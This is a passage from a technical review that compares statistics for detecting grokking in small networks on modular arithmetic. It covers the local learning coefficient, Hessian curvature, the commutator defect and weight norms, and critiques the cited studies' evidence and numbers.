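Readers of the replication asked how well cruder statistics would do. Some of them plotted the weight norm for nearly the same setup, with full-batch training on half of the addition table, and its curve looked much like the LLC's. One reader concluded that the two measure basically the same thing in this setup.

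The LLC has a serious problem as a detector if its curve turns at the same time as the weight norm's. The weight norm takes one pass over the weights and has no sampler to tune, so the LLC's extra computation would add nothing. The LLC's link to test loss might then come entirely from weight decay, which shrinks the weights while the network replaces its lookup table. One participant in the discussion thought that a simple account based on regularization already explained the training dynamics well enough.

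The replies gave two reasons to distinguish the LLC from the weight norm. First, the learning coefficient λ multiplies ln n in the free energy, while the weight norm enters through the prior, in a term that doesn't grow with n. Second, the two can move in opposite directions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* follows a transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. In some later stages of training, its LLC falls, meaning the solution becomes more degenerate, while its weight norm rises.

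That shows the two differ in general, but not that the LLC adds information on modular addition. A better test would be a run that groks while its weights grow. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports such runs for modular addition and subtraction, trained with the Adam optimizer and no weight decay. If the LLC fell on those runs just before test accuracy rose, weight shrinkage could not have caused the drop.

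### A hundred runs of a quadratic network

Cullen and colleagues report the most thorough LLC curves for modular addition. Their network has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that square their inputs, and it learns addition modulo 53 from 40% of the pairs. They used a squared-error loss, batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of only 0.00001. In the baseline setup, they trained for 100,000 epochs and saved a checkpoint every 100. They averaged the results over 100 seeds.

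The network fits its training data almost immediately. The LLC peaks before the network generalizes, then falls as accuracy rises on the validation data, which serve as the test set. It keeps falling after training and validation accuracy have levelled off, then plateaus. The Hessian trace also peaks before generalization, but it rises again at the end. The LLC curves were similar with different primes, widths, learning rates or weight decays.

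A detector that fired once the LLC had dropped some way below its peak could therefore lead the test-accuracy jump, while one that fired only at the plateau would lag it. Neither rule can be scored yet, because the paper describes the order of events on averaged curves and gives no firing times for individual runs. The time of grokking varies between seeds, so a broad average peak could hide either a tight or a loose link between the LLC and grokking in each run. Confirming a peak also takes time, because the LLC must first fall for a while. The study has no set of control runs in which the network memorizes and never generalizes, so the false-alarm rate of either rule is unknown.

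Cullen and colleagues also found that larger learning rates were associated with a lower LLC peak and milder grokking, which they measure as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the run. They suggest that larger steps steer the network away from complex solutions, but stress that this is only an interpretation. It may simply be that a larger learning rate takes the network through the same stages in fewer epochs, which would narrow the average gap regardless of the loss landscape's geometry.

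### Checking the formulas

The same paper derives exact LLCs for networks of this kind. For the network in the experiment, these values rank the two solutions in the wrong order, so they don't explain why the curve falls.

For the generalizing solution, the formula is λ = ½K(3p − 1), where K is the number of hidden neurons. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights, but one direction per neuron does not count because scaling the input weights up and the output weights down leaves the function unchanged. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is 80,896. The network has 162,816 weights, so the largest λ an ordinary minimum could have is 81,408, and the formula implies that the generalizing network is almost fully constrained.

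For the memorizing solution, the paper assumes that the input weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights change. It gives a range for the learning coefficient of ½p(2p − 1) to ½pK, or about 2,783 to 27,136. The true value should be at the top of that range, because the squared inputs contain products of a term in a and a term in b, and 1,024 random combinations of such products are independent.

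So the formulas give the generalizing network an LLC about three times that of the memorizing one, but the explanation of grokking requires it to be lower. Cullen and colleagues partly address this by calling 80,896 a "generic" reference value, which applies when every neuron makes a distinct contribution. If the trained network is equivalent to one with fewer distinct neurons, its effective width K_eff replaces K, and they acknowledge that this could make the LLC lower than predicted. The claimed order holds only if K_eff is 343 or less, about a third of the actual width. For the generalizing network's LLC to fall below the whole memorizing range, K_eff would have to be 35 or less.

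A reduction of this size is plausible because a generalizing network computes its answers from a limited set of waves. But the reduction is an assumption about the trained network and doesn't follow from the formulas. Counting the distinct neurons in the trained networks would test it directly.

The two formulas also cover different weights, with the memorizing formula counting only the output weights and the generalizing formula counting all of them. Cullen and colleagues present the first as an approximation for early training, when the hidden layer's weights have hardly changed, and the second as a description of late training, but they don't adjust the formulas to cover the same weights.

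Doing so changes little. The training loss depends on 1,124 pairs with 53 outputs each, or about 59,600 numbers. Each independent constraint contributes half a unit to λ, so a solution that fits these numbers exactly can't have a λ much above 29,800, even if every weight is free to vary. That is only slightly more than 27,136, so the generalizing solution would still need an effective width of about a third. The same reasoning on the full table of 2,809 pairs gives a ceiling of about 74,400, so 80,896 is too high for this network in any case.

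### Three answers on width

Cullen and colleagues tested the generalizing formula's prediction that the final LLC grows in proportion to both p and K. Their estimates grew that way, even though networks of every width generalized. They infer that a wide network is not just a narrow one with spare neurons attached. If so, the effective width would have to be a roughly constant fraction of the width, below a third, rather than a fixed number set by the task.

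Other networks behave differently. Panickssery and Vaintrob found only slightly higher estimates in their larger networks, even though the largest was more than three times the size of the smallest. Shirodkar and Narayanan trained 120 transformers modelled on the mainline network, at four widths with 30 seeds each. Among the 101 that grokked, the LLC showed no consistent trend with width, and increasing the sampling budget ninefold made no difference.

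Shirodkar and Narayanan treat the LLC's failure to separate networks of different widths as a weakness, because their own measures did separate them and took less compute. But width isn't known to measure the complexity of a trained network. If strong weight decay reduces every network to much the same Fourier circuits, an LLC that stays flat across widths may be correct. The quadratic networks had almost no weight decay, which would leave their extra neurons in use and could explain why their LLC rose with width. The sampler's settings could also explain it, since they determine which directions count toward the estimate, and the three groups used different settings. Until someone runs the same sampler on all these networks, an absolute LLC threshold taken from one of them shouldn't be applied to another.

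### Predicting the delay

Lakkapragada tried to predict from the free energy how long a transition would take, which is more ambitious than detecting one when it happens.

He borrowed the idea from chemistry, where the Arrhenius law relates the speed of a reaction to energy. He hypothesized that the delay between memorizing and grokking grows exponentially with the drop in free energy between them. He trained 500 networks with Panickssery and Vaintrob's architecture on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 53, and 168 of the networks grokked. For those, he estimated the LLC before and after grokking, calculated the change in free energy, and plotted it against the logarithm of the delay.

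The fitted line sloped in the direction he expected but explained little of the variation. He calls the result consistent with the hypothesis, which overstates the evidence, partly because the expected direction isn't clear. He defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which should be positive if grokking lowers free energy, and then states that it is negative. His line slopes downwards, although it should slope upwards under the formula as written.

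The analogy is also incomplete, because Lakkapragada measured only the start and end points, not the barrier between them. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the barrier that the molecules must cross, and two reactions that release the same energy can have very different barriers. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work.

He repeated the test on 60 tiny networks that pass through several transitions as they learn to store features. The slope was reversed, and it reversed again when he changed how he detected transitions in the loss curve. He judged that experiment inconclusive.

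Lakkapragada computed LLCs only for the runs that grokked. The other 332 addition networks trained on the same task with the same settings but did not grok, so their LLC curves would have given the false-alarm rate that is missing elsewhere.

In a side experiment, he also fitted a sine wave with two models, a wide ReLU network, which memorized, and a linear model built from waves, which generalized. The memorizing network had the lower LLC because so many of its weights were redundant. A low LLC by itself therefore isn't enough to show that a network has generalized. The two models had different architectures, so this result doesn't contradict the idea that the LLC falls within a single run.

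### The missing comparison with restricted and excluded loss

Three searches of arXiv turned up no grokking run with curves for the LLC, restricted loss and excluded loss, though one may exist elsewhere. The LLC studies did not use the mainline network, and they dated the transition by test loss or accuracy. Comparing the LLC with restricted and excluded loss wouldn't require modular addition, since *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) computes both losses for four runs on a task where the correct answers form a checkerboard over a 48 × 48 grid.

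Nanda and colleagues have made the mainline checkpoints public, so the main obstacle is computation, though the amount isn't prohibitive. Shirodkar and Narayanan used 4,400 forward and backward passes for each checkpoint. At that rate, the roughly 400 stored checkpoints would need about 1.8 million passes, some 44 times as many as the training run. The computation needed grows quickly for larger models. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor for a two-layer language model, using 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint.

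The mainline run would be a particularly good test of what the LLC tracks, because test loss stays high throughout circuit formation while the weights shrink. If the LLC tracked test loss, it would stay high until cleanup and then drop, giving a late signal of something test loss already shows. If it tracked the weights, it would start to fall near epoch 1,400 and mark the end of memorization, which the weight norm already does and takes much less compute to measure. A third pattern, such as a bend where neither of the other curves has one, would be the best evidence that the LLC detects something they don't.

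## Curvature and the commutator defect

Estimating the LLC requires sampling a region around each checkpoint. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends at the checkpoint itself and takes much less computation. Cullen and colleagues plotted it alongside the LLC. A newer statistic, the commutator defect, depends on curvature but can be computed from gradients alone. On slow runs, it reportedly raises an alarm when about 95% of the time to grokking still remains. An alarm that early may have more to do with the end of memorization than with grokking.

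### The Hessian and its trace

If the weights change by a small vector δ, the loss changes by about g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Entry (i, j) of H is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction, so the largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so it measures total curvature.

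The mainline network has over 200,000 weights, so its Hessian H has more than 40 billion entries. Automatic differentiation can compute the product Hv for any vector v without forming H, by differentiating g·v, where g is the gradient. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) estimates the largest eigenvalue with 50 iterations of a method that uses such products.

Cullen and colleagues estimate the trace of H with Hutchinson's estimator, which averages vᵀHv over many random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1. Suppose H has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal positions. With v = (1, 1) the product is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and with v = (1, −1) it is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The average is 5, which is the trace. The diagonal entries always count in full because (±1)² = 1, while the off-diagonal entries cancel on average.

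Away from a minimum, the trace of the Hessian can be misleading. The function x² − y² curves up in one direction and down in the other, so the trace is zero although the function isn't flat.

### The same function with different curvature

Take a network with two weights that computes f(x) = uvx, and train it on one example, x = 1 with target 1. With the loss ½(uv − 1)², every pair of weights with uv = 1 fits perfectly and computes the same function. At such a point the Hessian is

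H = [v², 1; 1, u²],

with trace u² + v². For u = v = 1 the trace is 2, and for u = 10 and v = 0.1 it is 100.01. The other eigenvalue is zero in both cases, so the largest eigenvalue changes by the same factor of 50. The exact LLC is ½ at both points, because only one direction changes the function.

The trace in this example is also the sum of squared weights. Weight decay would lower it without changing what the network computes, so a fall in the trace may partly reflect a fall in the weight norm.

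Cross-entropy loss adds another complication because it can become flatter just because the network becomes more confident, including about answers it has memorized. With two possible answers and a margin of m for the correct one, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its second derivative with respect to m is close to e^(−m) when m is large. Raising the margin from 3 to 18 reduces this curvature from 0.045 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Squared-error loss doesn't have this property.

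### The trace during grokking

Cullen and colleagues trained their networks with a squared-error loss and used 100 random vectors for each trace estimate. The averaged trace closely follows the LLC through its early peak and its fall during generalization. Once accuracy has levelled off, the trace starts to rise while the LLC is still falling.

This divergence comes too late to mark the start of cleanup, which in the mainline run precedes most of the rise in test accuracy. It could mark a later part of cleanup, since the mainline test loss keeps falling until about epoch 14,000. Cullen and colleagues suggest that continued training, influenced by weight decay, simplifies the network further while sharpening the directions that still matter.

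However, their weight decay was very weak. If it works as in AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.00001 multiply each weight by 1 − 10⁻⁹ per step. Over 100,000 epochs of nine batches each, this would shrink a weight by less than 0.1%, far too little to erase a lookup table. The trace can also rise without any cleanup. In the two-weight network, it rises whenever u and v drift apart, even though the function stays the same.

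Cullen and colleagues compared the trace with the LLC, accuracy and loss. The link to cleanup remains a guess because they did not plot the trace against restricted loss, excluded loss or the weights at unused frequencies, any of which could show whether leftover memorization was disappearing.

The earlier peak also does not appear in every run. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, measured the trace for a network with the mainline architecture, also trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, and found that it decreased continuously during training. Their cross-entropy loss may explain the difference, because growing confidence flattens the loss while the network is still memorizing. A detector that fires when the trace peaks would not fire in such a run.

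### Flat networks that only memorize

Harwani changed the curvature directly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which minimizes the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. He trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113, with five seeds per setting. SAM without weight decay produced much flatter networks, but they continued to memorize. With both SAM and weight decay, the networks generalized in as little as a quarter of the epochs needed with weight decay alone.

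Harwani tested a claim by Han and colleagues that grokking requires a flat solution. He found flat networks that memorize, which shows only that flatness isn't sufficient. He also found that sharp solutions often generalize, which bears more directly on whether flatness is necessary. The flat memorizing networks matter most for a detector, because any rule that fires when curvature gets low enough would give false alarms on them.

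He also proves that the trace can be identical for a network that memorizes and one that generalizes. The inputs are lists of d values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. One network has a separate neuron for every training example, and the other has a neuron for each pattern in the first few values. In both, each training input activates exactly one neuron, at the same strength r, so the trace is r² + (d + 1)/r². With d = 10 and r = 1, it is 12 for both a memorizing network with 500 neurons and a generalizing one with four. This rules out using a fixed value of the trace to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The proof compares only the end points, however, so curvature could still change between them.

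Another weakness of the largest eigenvalue is that it can depend on the learning rate. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh, so the steps overshoot by more and more once h exceeds 2/η. Real networks often train with their largest eigenvalue near this limit, a regime known as the edge of stability. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* that generalization there depends on all the Hessian's eigenvalues, and that neither the largest one nor the trace is a sufficient measure. AdamW rescales its steps, so the 2/η limit doesn't apply directly to the mainline run, but comparisons of the largest eigenvalue across learning rates probably still need caution.

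### The commutator defect

Suppose we take one gradient step on a batch A of training examples and then one on a batch B, and compare the result with taking the same steps in the opposite order. If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order wouldn't matter. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures the difference with the commutator defect

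D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after the two orders, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, and η is a step size fixed at 0.001. Xu had reported both the raw difference and a normalized version in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026).

Each value of D takes four forward and backward passes, and Xu reports the median of nine values. That makes 36 passes per checkpoint, compared with the 4,400 that Shirodkar and Narayanan used for an LLC estimate. The detector fires at the first step where D is above both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements.

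Xu describes D as a measure of curvature, but it also depends heavily on the gradients. For small steps,

D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖),

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians on the two batches. The top of this fraction contains one gradient in each term and the bottom contains two. If both gradients shrink to a tenth of their size while the Hessians stay the same, D becomes ten times larger.

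A single weight w shows how far this can go. Let batch A have the loss ½a(w − x_A)² and batch B the loss ½b(w − x_B)². The curvatures a and b cancel, leaving

D = |x_A − x_B| / (|w − x_A| |w − x_B|).

If the two minima are at 0 and 0.1, moving the weight from 10 to 1 raises D 110-fold, from 0.001 to 0.11. The curvature stays the same, and D rises because the weight is approaching values that fit both batches. A network that is finishing memorization is in a similar position.

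The effect may be weaker in a real transformer, because under cross-entropy loss the curvature shrinks along with the gradients as the network grows more confident. But the gradients may well shrink faster, because gradients from different examples can cancel each other, unlike positive curvatures. Plotting the numerator and denominator separately would show how much each contributes to the rise.

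### Lead times and false alarms

Xu tested the detector on six operations modulo 97. The model was a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 weights, trained on half of each operation's table with a weight decay of 1. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² grokked, on average between steps 1,900 and 3,400, but a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab did not.

In all 12 grokking runs, three for each operation, the alarm came before test accuracy reached 90%. The lead ranged from 600 to 1,600 steps and averaged 1,117. Xu reports a sign test with p = 2⁻¹², which rejects the hypothesis that the alarm is equally likely to come before or after the jump. However, any event early in training would also pass this test.

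For the operations that didn't grok, the defect rose to 30–50 times its baseline, well past the factor of ten in the firing rule. In the runs that grokked, it rose to at least 513 times the baseline, so a threshold of 100 would have separated the two groups. But Xu notes that the two groups' curves overlap early and that the separation is visible only in retrospect. A higher threshold would also be crossed later, so the published leads don't apply to it. When networks were trained without weight decay on the four operations that had grokked, the defect showed a comparable rise but the networks didn't generalize.

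Some of these alarms may have been partly correct. Xu says only that no operation in the failing group exceeded 78% test accuracy, where guessing would give 1%. If those networks got anywhere near 78%, they had partly generalized, and the defect may have responded to a real but incomplete transition. This explanation is less plausible for the alarms in runs without weight decay.

### Why the lead grows with the length of the run

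Xu then repeated the experiment at six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01, for 108 runs in total. Across 43 grokking runs with a detectable alarm, the lead grew as the 1.27 power of the time to grokking. Xu concludes that the warning improves as training slows down.

The same four operations grokked at every learning rate, so there should be about 72 grokking runs. As many as 29 are therefore missing from the fit, presumably because the detector did not fire in time. Most of these were probably fast runs, because at the highest learning rates the defect peaked at only about 20–60, barely above the fixed floor of 20.

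An exponent above 1 can't hold indefinitely, because the lead can't be longer than the time to grokking. The fits in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, also by Xu, already exceed this limit on the slowest runs. The paper applies the detector to SCAN, a command-translation task, and Dyck, which involves tracking how deeply parentheses are nested. For SCAN, the fitted lead is 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network groks. The slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000, so the formula gives a lead of about 139,600 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training. The actual lead was 112,000 steps. For the slowest Dyck run, the formula gives a lead of about 70,600 steps, although the jump came at step 68,000.

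An exponent above 1 can also arise without any predictive power. A detector that always fires at step 1,000 would have a lead of 500 steps on a run that groks at step 1,500 and 99,000 steps on one that groks at step 100,000. On logarithmic axes, the line relating lead to grokking time for these two runs has a slope of 1.26, almost the same as Xu's exponent. The R² of 0.97 doesn't establish predictive power either, because the lead is calculated from the time to grokking and the two are bound to rise together if the detector fires early.

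The individual runs in the follow-up look rather like this imaginary detector:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm at step | Grokking at step |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |

On SCAN, someone who saw the alarm at step 1,500 could not have known whether grokking was 2,500 or 14,500 steps away. One SCAN run grokked at step 2,500 without any alarm. On Dyck, an alarm at step 200 falls within the first three measurements, which also set the baseline.

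For modular arithmetic, the learning-rate results suggest that the alarm marks different events in fast and slow runs. Xu found that the time to grokking is roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, so we can convert each alarm to the equivalent step at a learning rate of 0.001. The figures below are approximate averages over the four operations, except that the middle row is for addition alone:

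| Learning rate | Grokking at step | Lead | Alarm at step | Equivalent step at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 136,000 | 128,000 | 8,000 | 240 |
| 0.0001 | 32,600 | 30,000 | 2,600 | 260 |
| 0.001 | 2,700 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Xu treats step 500 at a learning rate of 0.001 as after memorization. On that scale, the alarm in the two slower settings fires at around step 250, when the network may still be fitting its training data. In the fastest of these settings, it fires more than a thousand steps after memorization, so the 1,100-step lead is much better evidence of a change during the plateau than the 128,000-step lead.

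The firing rule may cause part of this difference. At a low learning rate, the network has hardly changed by the third measurement, so the baseline comes from an almost untrained network. At a high learning rate, the network may already have learned much of its training set by then, which would raise the baseline and delay the alarm. Knowing the training accuracy at each alarm would help show whether this happens.

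### Suppressing and boosting the defect

Xu also tested whether the change that the defect detects plays a causal role in grokking. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of points, showed that a single direction explains 68–83% of the variation in the attention weights over a run. The difference between θ_AB and θ_BA lies almost entirely outside the subspace that the main directions span, as a random vector in a space of 290,000 dimensions would. The part inside the subspace was still 1.8–2.9 times as large as for a random subspace of the same size.

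In the suppression experiment, Xu kept the part of the gradient inside a 16-dimensional subspace found in an earlier run and shrank the rest, called orthogonal gradient flow. Removing three quarters of this flow delayed grokking by 600–800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs. Xu concludes that the flow is necessary for grokking.

The complete suppression of grokking proves little, because confining the gradient to 16 random directions also prevented it. Few networks could learn much with 16 directions out of 290,000. Weight decay presumably also kept shrinking weights that the remaining gradient could not rebuild.

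The partial suppression looks more specific because its random version delayed grokking by less than 50 steps, but that version is a weak control. A random 16-dimensional subspace contains almost none of the gradient, so shrinking everything outside it is nearly the same as shrinking the whole gradient. AdamW would largely cancel that change because it divides its updates by the gradient's recent size. A better control would keep 16 directions that contain as much of the gradient as Xu's do but come from a run that never grokked.

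To increase the defect, Xu pushed the weights along the direction of θ_AB − θ_BA every 50 steps, by up to 500 times the size of a gradient step. All 27 runs, including controls pushed in random directions, grokked at about the usual time, near step 3,200. So there is no evidence that a larger defect makes grokking happen earlier on modular addition. The defect may still be useful for detecting grokking even if it doesn't cause it.

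The other tasks gave different results. On Dyck, a single push cut the time to grokking by about half. On SCAN, it stopped the network from grokking within its training budget, while a little added noise brought grokking forward to about step 8,500. The follow-up reports this as a 32% improvement on the fastest ordinary run, but that run grokked at about step 9,500, so the improvement is about 11%.

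### Replication and a test on the mainline run

All three papers on the commutator defect are preprints by Xu alone. The second and third use different tasks and networks, but they share the same firing rule and much of the same analysis. A search for other studies of the defect returned only Xu's papers.

Independent checks would be especially valuable because some of the published numbers conflict. For a slow version of modular addition that grokked near step 570,000, Xu reports an average lead of about 558,000 steps. That is about 0.98 of the time to grokking, but Xu gives the fraction as 0.55. The example run plotted for the same setting has a lead of about 400,000 steps. Xu has released the code and estimates that reproducing the whole modular arithmetic paper takes about nine hours on one Apple computer.

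The mainline checkpoints would provide a separate test. Nanda and colleagues used full-batch training, so measuring the defect would require drawing small batches just for that purpose. At 36 passes for each of roughly 400 checkpoints, this would take about 14,400 passes, fewer than the 40,000 in the training run. An alarm near epoch 1,400 would support the view that the defect marks the end of memorization, and one near epoch 9,400 would link it to cleanup. In either case, repeating the measurement on a run without weight decay would show whether the alarm depends on a circuit forming.

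## Weight norms as a transition signal

The weight norm takes less computation than any other statistic compared here, and one theory of why grokking happens is based on it. If weight decay drives the network's change from a lookup table to a general rule, a falling norm should show how far the change has gone. Experiments support part of this theory, because fixing the norm at different values strongly affects how long a network takes to generalize. But this effect doesn't establish that the norm can show when generalization occurs.

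### Why the norm should fall

While the network is fitting its training data, the gradient of the loss is large and can make the weights grow. Once the training loss is close to zero, so is its gradient, and little opposes weight decay. If weight decay acted alone, the weight norm would shrink from w₀ to w_c in time ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, where γ is the decay rate, so halving γ would double this time.

In practice the loss gradient limits how far the weights shrink, because smaller weights mean smaller logits and a higher loss. How far the norm can fall depends on how much norm the solution needs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* models the norm of a circuit as w^(1/κ)P, where w is the factor that scales its logits, P is its norm when w = 1, and κ is a positive constant. With κ = 2, doubling the logits multiplies the norm by 1.41. A circuit with half the P gives the same logits at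 half the norm, so a network that switches to it can keep its low training loss and reduce its weight penalty.

In a simulation of a memorizing circuit and a more efficient generalizing circuit, the total weight norm falls as the generalizing circuit takes over. Generalization is delayed only if the network also learns that circuit more slowly. If it learns both equally fast, test loss falls with training loss from the start.

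Liu and colleagues explain why the general rule should need smaller weights. If the embedding places the numbers in a useful order, the rest of the network has to learn roughly p cases. If the embedding is random, it has to learn roughly p² cases. For p = 113, that is 12,769 cases instead of 113.

### The L and the U

*Omnigrok*, by Liu and colleagues, treats the weight norm as the central variable. They trained networks while rescaling the weights to a fixed norm after every step, then recorded the training and test losses at each norm. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero above some value w_c, while the test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near w_c. A network that starts well above w_c therefore fits its training data quickly, reaches the flat part of the L, and generalizes only when something reduces its norm.

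They tested this on a small regression task, in which one network learns to imitate another from 100 examples. With the initial weights doubled, the network never generalized without weight decay. It generalized late with weak decay and sooner with strong decay. The time to fit the training data did not depend on the decay, and the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts. With the initial weights halved, the network generalized quickly regardless of the decay.

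Grokking on algorithmic tasks doesn't require enlarged initial weights. Liu and colleagues found that on these tasks the weight norm rose far above its initial value during overfitting and dropped below it when the network generalized. Holding the norm low throughout training almost removed the delay in generalization. One of their examples fits the account less well, because a network that predicts a property of molecules grokked without any weight decay. They attribute this to implicit regularization.

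### A critical norm

If w_c were a fixed number, a detector could fire when the norm reached it. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, looked for such a number in six networks trained on addition modulo 97. Every 2,000 steps they logged the root-mean-square norm, which is the weight norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. In the five networks of width 512 (three feedforward networks and two transformers), this norm averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032, at the step where test accuracy reached 99%. Manir and Rupa conclude that a network's width sets the threshold and the other settings determine how quickly the network reaches it.

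The evidence for this is thin. Each network was trained only once, and the five values range from 0.0160 to 0.0254. Both extremes come from the same transformer design, with weight decays of 5 and 1, so weight decay seems to move the threshold as well. The sixth network, with width 256, grokked at 0.0695.

Manir and Rupa stress that a ReLU network and a GELU network (GELU is a smoother activation function) grokked at nearly the same weight norm, although the ReLU network's delay was 6.9 times as long. But the ReLU network had half the weight decay, and its delay was 3.3 times as long as that of a GELU network with the same weight decay.

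The delays are also too long to be explained by shrinkage of the initial weights alone. In the transformer with a weight decay of 1, decay alone would take the norm from its initial value to its value at grokking in about 1,600 steps, but the actual delay was 58,000 steps. Manir and Rupa describe the norm falling rapidly to a low plateau, with grokking near the bottom. On a curve like that, the norm could be close to its "critical" value for tens of thousands of steps before test accuracy changes.

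Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found a much closer match by varying one setting at a time. They trained a feedforward network on addition modulo 59 and recorded the weight norm when test accuracy reached 90%. This norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as they increased the training set from 30% to 65% of the pairs. With a weight decay of 3, it stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grokking changed sevenfold.

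Other settings did change the weight norm at which grokking occurred. Reducing the weight decay from 3 to 0.3 raised it from 49 to 63, and increasing the modulus from 29 to 97 raised it from 42 to 67. A norm threshold measured on one setup therefore works only for runs with nearly the same setup.

### A ratio instead of a fixed norm

Dividing by the norm at the end of memorization might remove some of this dependence on the setup. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked the norm every 100 steps in 20 configurations of a feedforward network, trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. In the 14 runs with a real delay, the norm was always lower when test accuracy reached 95% than when training accuracy reached 99%. The median ratio of the later norm to the earlier one was 0.42, and the middle half of the runs lay between 0.31 and 0.54.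 Kataria conjectures that networks generalize when the ratio crosses a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5.

That spread is a problem for a detector with a fixed threshold. At least a quarter of these runs generalized with the ratio still above 0.5, so a detector that fired when the ratio fell to 0.5 would lag the test-accuracy jump in those runs. A detector that fired at 0.3 would lag it in about three quarters of the runs.

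Kataria also found that the weight norm at the end of memorization did not predict the time to grokking (the rank correlation was 0.06), but that networks whose norms fell faster generalized sooner. Kataria reports no coefficient for the second finding, and an appendix lists a correlation above 0.5 as a prediction still to be tested. Part of this relationship may be automatic. If every run generalizes at a norm ratio of about 0.42, its norm falls by about 58% during the delay, so a shorter delay necessarily means a faster average fall. Measuring the rate in the first few hundred steps after memorization would avoid this problem and could give a forecast during the run.

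A larger sweep in the same paper gives another reason to doubt that the delay before generalization is just the time old weights take to decay. Across 297 runs that grokked, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the 0.64 power of the weight decay and the 0.50 power of the learning rate. In AdamW the rate of decay is the product of the two, so both powers would be 1 if decay alone set the delay. Doubling the weight decay would then have halved the time, but it shortened it by only about 36%.

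### Holding the norm fixed

None of these measurements can show whether the norm drives the transition or only accompanies it. Truong and colleagues tested this by clamping the norm. After each optimizer step, they rescaled all the weights by a single factor so that the total norm equaled a fixed multiple of the norm at which unclamped runs had grokked. The optimizer could still change the direction of the weights and how the norm was divided among layers. Each clamped run had the same initial weights and training pairs as an unclamped control.

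These are the median numbers of steps to 90% test accuracy at a learning rate of 0.001, with 16 seeds per setting:

| Norm held, relative to free runs | Feedforward network | One-layer attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

The networks generalized at every norm in the table, so generalization did not require any particular one of these norms, but the norm changed how long they took. For the feedforward network, the time grew as e^(7.6ρ), where ρ is the relative norm, up to ρ = 1.25. Each additional 10% of norm roughly doubled the feedforward network's time and multiplied the attention network's by almost five. At higher norms the growth slowed. Raising the learning rate eightfold had a smaller effect, shortening the feedforward network's time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

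Repeated rescaling does not seem to disturb training by itself, because the clamp at ρ = 1.00 applies the same operation and the network still grokked at about its usual time. When the weights were rescaled only once, the median grokking time varied by only a factor of 1.2 across relative norms from 0.70 to 1.30, because the norm was free to drift back.

The clamp could also be another form of regularization. Truong and colleagues accept this for norms below the free-run value, where stronger weight decay gives the same speed-up. They argue that the delays at high norms are different, because no value of weight decay makes a network grok at norms of 63 to 71. But their own free runs with a weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of 63. Their comparison covers only decays of 1 and above, so weaker decay may reproduce some of the delay.

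*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) also reports a speed-up at low norms. In its experiments, a clamp alone made every seed grok, a median of 8.6 times faster than usual, and lower norms gave larger speed-ups. But lowering the norm too far can delay or prevent generalization. When Truong and colleagues held a network for addition modulo 31 at 15% below its free-run norm, it memorized its training pairs but didn't generalize within its budget.

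### Large weights or large logits

The clamp changes the logits as well as the weight norm, because scaling up the weights also scales up the logits. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the two effects by dividing the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. This can reduce the logits without changing the weights, so the norm stays at the value set by the clamp.

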